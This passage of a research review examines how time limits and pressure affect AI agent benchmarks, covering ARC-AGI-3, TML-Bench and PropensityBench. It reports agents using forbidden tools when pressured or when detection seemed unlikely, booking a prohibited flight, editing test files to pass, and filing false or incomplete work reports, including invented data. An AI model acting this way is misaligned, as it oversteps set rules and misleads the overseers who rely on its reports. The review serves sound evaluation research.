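Some of the increase comes from changes in the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used the second harness for its perfect score.

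OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning probably has to take more actions to relearn the rules, so a score based on actions is especially sensitive to whether the agent keeps that reasoning.

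Longer reasoning raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, whereas it lowered them on Gaia2. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort test also cost less, at about $26,000 compared with $38,000 at low effort. Reasoning doesn't count as an action on ARC-AGI-3, but on Gaia2 it uses up the time the agent has to act.

### Does the score hide what an agent solved?

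Critics objected at launch that a score below 1% made it look as if models could solve almost nothing, even though the score doesn't show how many levels they completed. A hypothetical agent that completes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as people would score 25%. An agent that completes only the first three levels, with as many actions as people, would score higher, at 6/15, or 40%.

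The Decoder pointed out at launch that ARC Prize measured people and models on different scales. A game counted as 100% solvable if at least two people finished it, while a model scores 100% only if it reaches human-level efficiency on every game. The score therefore doesn't compare a model with average human success.

ARC Prize counts actions mainly because it defines intelligence partly by how efficiently a system learns something new. An agent that tries every possibility may eventually complete a level without understanding it, and if only completion counted, it would score the same as an agent that worked out the rules. ARC Prize squares the ratio because an agent that took twice as many actions as people would otherwise score 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous.

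Efficiency is worth measuring for these reasons, but it does not have to be combined with completion in a single number. ARC Prize could publish the share of levels completed alongside the score, which would show that Agent A finished the game and Agent B did not.

Results since launch have made the dispute less important for the best models. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with the harness that preserves its reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected agents to need far more exploration than people even in games they solved. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Ranking such models by completion or by efficiency should therefore give similar results, but the choice still matters for weaker models and for programs that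 search by brute force.

### When a designer should reward speed

A designer can decide whether to reward speed or economy by asking whether a later or longer correct answer would be worth less to the person who needs it. The cab is of little use if it arrives after the meeting has started. For most of Terminal-Bench's tasks, a delay reduces the value of the result only slightly or not at all, since a program that compiles after 40 minutes works as well as one that compiles after 20.

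The answer also helps the designer choose what to count. If delay hurts the user, the clock should run while the model thinks, as it does in Gaia2. If each attempt uses up something scarce, such as a chemist's limited supply of a sample, the score should count attempts and ignore thinking time, as ARC-AGI-3 does. If the user mainly cares about cost, the designer should report dollars, since neither minutes nor actions measure cost well.

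The penalty for lateness should match how quickly the answer loses value. A task like catching a train justifies a hard deadline, while a report that becomes slightly less useful each day calls for a gradual deduction. If a late answer is worth just as much as an early one, finishing early should earn no extra credit.

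## TML-Bench and PropensityBench: quality and rule-keeping under short deadlines

When speed has no value in itself, a short deadline can do harm in two ways. A quick, mediocre solution can outscore a careful one that is unfinished when time runs out. The agent may also skip checks or break rules to finish in time. Researchers have measured the first effect fairly directly, but most experiments on the second combine the deadline with threats, failing tools or other pressure.

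### Four, ten and twenty minutes

*TML-Bench* gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for each of four Kaggle competitions, including one on predicting which customers will leave a bank. It tests ten open-weight models and scores each model at each time limit by the median of its first five successful runs.

Producing a fast baseline and improving it repeatedly are different abilities. For a baseline, the agent loads the data, trains a standard model and saves predictions in the right format, which mostly means writing familiar code with few mistakes. To improve on it, the agent has to set aside some data for testing, think of a change, retrain, and judge whether the gain is real or luck. Suppose the baseline takes 90 seconds and each further experiment takes 100. The agent then has time for one experiment in 240 seconds, five in 600 and eleven in 1,200, so a test with the shortest limit measures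 little besides the baseline.

On these competitions, though, the best agents gained little from the extra time. The bank competition's score is the chance that a model ranks a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed. The best median rose by only about 0.001, from 0.9267 at 240 seconds (MiniMax-M2.1) to 0.9280 at 1,200 seconds (GPT OSS 120B). In a competition to forecast foot traffic, MiniMax-M2.1 led at all three limits. Its error fell by 1.6% between 240 and 600 seconds and by another 0.4% by 1,200 seconds.

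Longer time limits probably improved scores overall, but not in every case. Ten models and four competitions give 40 score curves, of which 17 got worse at least once as the limit rose and 23 never did. If the limit had no effect, only about one curve in six, or roughly 7 of the 40, would never get worse. Chance could also account for many of the declines, since each point is based on five runs.

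The comparison does not isolate the effect of time, because the 1,200-second runs also used different instructions that focused on XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data. The medians leave out failed runs, so a model that often times out can still score well, and readers have to check its success rate separately. The main leaderboard takes each model's best result across the three limits in each competition, so it doesn't show which model to choose for a four-minute job.

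The benchmark's timeout rule can also discourage checking, because a run that exceeds the limit fails even when a valid submission exists. Suppose an agent has a submission that is valid with 90% probability, and a last check would fix any fault but has a 20% chance of running past the limit. The agent succeeds 90% of the time if it submits at once, but only 80% of the time if it checks first. If the harness graded the saved file after a timeout, checking first would succeed 98% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9).

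### Tests that run but miss the fault

Extra time may improve only what an agent can check for itself. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong et al., 2026) studies agents that write mocks, which stand in for the outside services a program depends on. To test payment software, for example, a programmer might write a fake bank that fails on the first request and approves the second. A good test also checks that the software contacted the bank exactly twice, because otherwise software that wrongly sends a third request would still pass.

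Ning and colleagues ran coding agents on 165 such tasks with different time limits. With more time, the agents produced more tests that ran successfully, up to a point, but their mocks did not become more faithful to how the real services behave. This makes sense because an agent can run a test, read the error and fix it, but can't tell from a passing test that it checks the wrong thing.

This experiment comes closest to showing how a deadline affects verification, since a shorter limit leaves agents less time to validate and repair their work. But an agent that runs out of time before a check has not necessarily decided to skip it. Showing haste would require evidence that agents check less when they believe time is short, even if they still have time to check.

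### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break an explicit rule under pressure. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would cause.

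The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the software behind the tool is at fault, not the agent's call. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It has up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 12 more after each of 12 increasingly urgent messages, for a maximum of 156 turns. The run ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

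Each scenario has six versions, one for each type of pressure: time, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, and assurances that nobody is watching closely. The table shows how often five of the twelve models used the forbidden tool, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Before any pressure | Time pressure | Range across the other five types |
|---|---|---|---|
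| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 8.5–11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 7.2–17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 35.7–55.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 70.3–82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 73.9–81.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 42.8–49.0% |

Time pressure had about the same effect as other types of pressure. Results varied far more between models than between types of pressure. When asked directly, almost all the models answered that the forbidden tool was not allowed.

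### How much of this comes from the deadline

Sehwag and colleagues built the time messages from a deadline and four other components: the consequences of delay, the urgency of the task, changes in resources, and how often someone checks on progress. At the highest intensity, the agent has less than an hour, delay would cause almost irreversible losses, and the sender may be a board member. The deadline exists only in the message text, since the harness limits turns rather than minutes.

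The other five types of pressure also include a deadline, so comparing them with time pressure does not show what a deadline adds. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to complete a security audit while the permitted tool kept failing. In one message, the deadline was about seven weeks away and unauthorized actions had a 60% chance of detection. In a later message, the deadline was 96 hours away and the chance of detection was about 9%. The model cited both the deadline and the low risk of detection when it chose the forbidden tool.

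The timing of the violations also suggests that a close deadline was not the main cause. Averaged across models and types of pressure, 35% of them came before any pressure message, and another 23% came between the first and second messages, when the deadline was still more than six months away. An imminent deadline cannot explain that 58%. Only about 4% came after the last two messages, which put the deadline less than an hour away, though this share is low partly because the agents most likely to break the rule had already done so.

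Repeated failure is another possible cause. The score before any pressure covers at most 12 turns, while the score under pressure covers up to 156, so agents under pressure had more failed attempts and more chances to use the forbidden tool. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would help separate the effect of pressure from that of a longer run.

The tools are simulated, and a scenario with one broken tool and one conspicuously forbidden tool may look like a test. An agent that recognizes this might behave unusually well, or might break the rule because nothing real is at stake. The rates also depend heavily on wording. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, its average rate of use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and from 15.8% to 59.3% for o4-mini, although the instructions still warned against it by name. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an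 agent would break a rule in ordinary work.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found a similar pattern when a deadline conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. The agent decided that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent explained that no permitted route existed. Across all tasks, GPT-4o followed 71% of its constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%.

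The Tokyo deadline applies to the traveler, and the agent has no reason to work quickly. The example shows that urgent wording can affect how an agent resolves a conflict between a goal and a rule, but not that an agent with 20 minutes is more likely to break rules than one with two hours.

### Tests on newer models

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) asked seven 2026 models what they would do in workplace dilemmas that each offered a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. Time pressure was one of five conditions. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas, 140 of which involved time pressure. When told to assume human impulses such as stress, they chose it in 64 of 700.

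These answers did not predict what the models did as agents. In a second experiment, Ozer and Nti gave five of the models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by editing the test file or by writing code that broke the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, cheated in 86% of its runs, while two Claude models never cheated.

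The second experiment varied repeated failure and the threat of shutdown, but not time. Its planned test found no clear effect of pressure after correcting for multiple hypotheses. Adding a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further runs. The conflicting instructions therefore seem to have mattered much more than the pressure.

Two other 2026 experiments, neither of which varied a deadline, also give little reason to assume that all kinds of pressure have the same effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* told models playing puzzle games that they would be punished or replaced if they lost, and reported that this affected cheating less than expected. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* found violation rates of 11.4% for GPT-5.4 and 10.1% for GLM-5 in simulated businesses where the agents had a financial target and nobody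 encouraged them to break a rule.

### Skipped work and false claims

Agents also skip work and misreport what they did in studies that don't compare deadlines. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

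*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same thing in real programming sessions. In one session, an agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, so the change had no effect there. An evaluator who found such a report after a 20-minute run could easily blame the deadline, but the agent might have written the same report with much more time.

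*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) isolated one kind of pressure by giving seven models research tasks that had missing data, both with and without instructions that forbade them to stop, ask questions or report failure. Many agents invented data in both conditions, but they were more likely to hide it with those instructions. The result is a concern for harnesses that keep an agent from finishing early, but it does not show the effect of a time limit.

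*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) used an actual deadline but did not test whether it made agents hasty. Agents requested changes that had to reach a target system within 30 seconds. In normal operation, 23 changes missed the deadline, and the agents accepted 21 of them as fulfilled. They had read some information back before 20 of those 21 false reports, so most of the errors did not come from skipping the check altogether. The researchers tried other deadlines only by re-scoring the same runs.

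### What an ordinary limit probably does

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a deadline on rule-breaking or false claims. An ordinary benchmark limit states a number of minutes or hours, without threats or messages from the board, and normally leaves a permitted way to finish. The high rates in *PropensityBench* therefore do not show that such a limit makes agents dishonest. There is better evidence that a short deadline lowers quality, since Claude Opus 5.5 did worse work on OWE-Bench when its instructions stated a shorter limit. But it still reserved time for a final check, so a deadline does not always make an agent skip one.

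The risk is probably greatest when the limit is too short to do the task properly. The agent is then in a situation like the one in PropensityBench, where it can succeed only by taking a forbidden shortcut. A designer can reduce this risk by checking that a complete solution, including its tests, fits comfortably within the limit. The grader should also look for deleted tests, edited scoring files and unsupported claims, because a score based only on the final output may reward them.

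A direct experiment would give agents the same feasible task and the same generous enforced time limit, but tell some that they have 20 minutes and others that they have two hours. Researchers could then count the tests each agent ran, the rules it broke and the false statements in its final report. Because the harness would not stop either group early, any difference would come from how much time the agents believed they had.

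If 10% of agents break a rule with the long deadline and 15% do with the short one, such an experiment would need about 680 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small study could easily miss an effect of this size.
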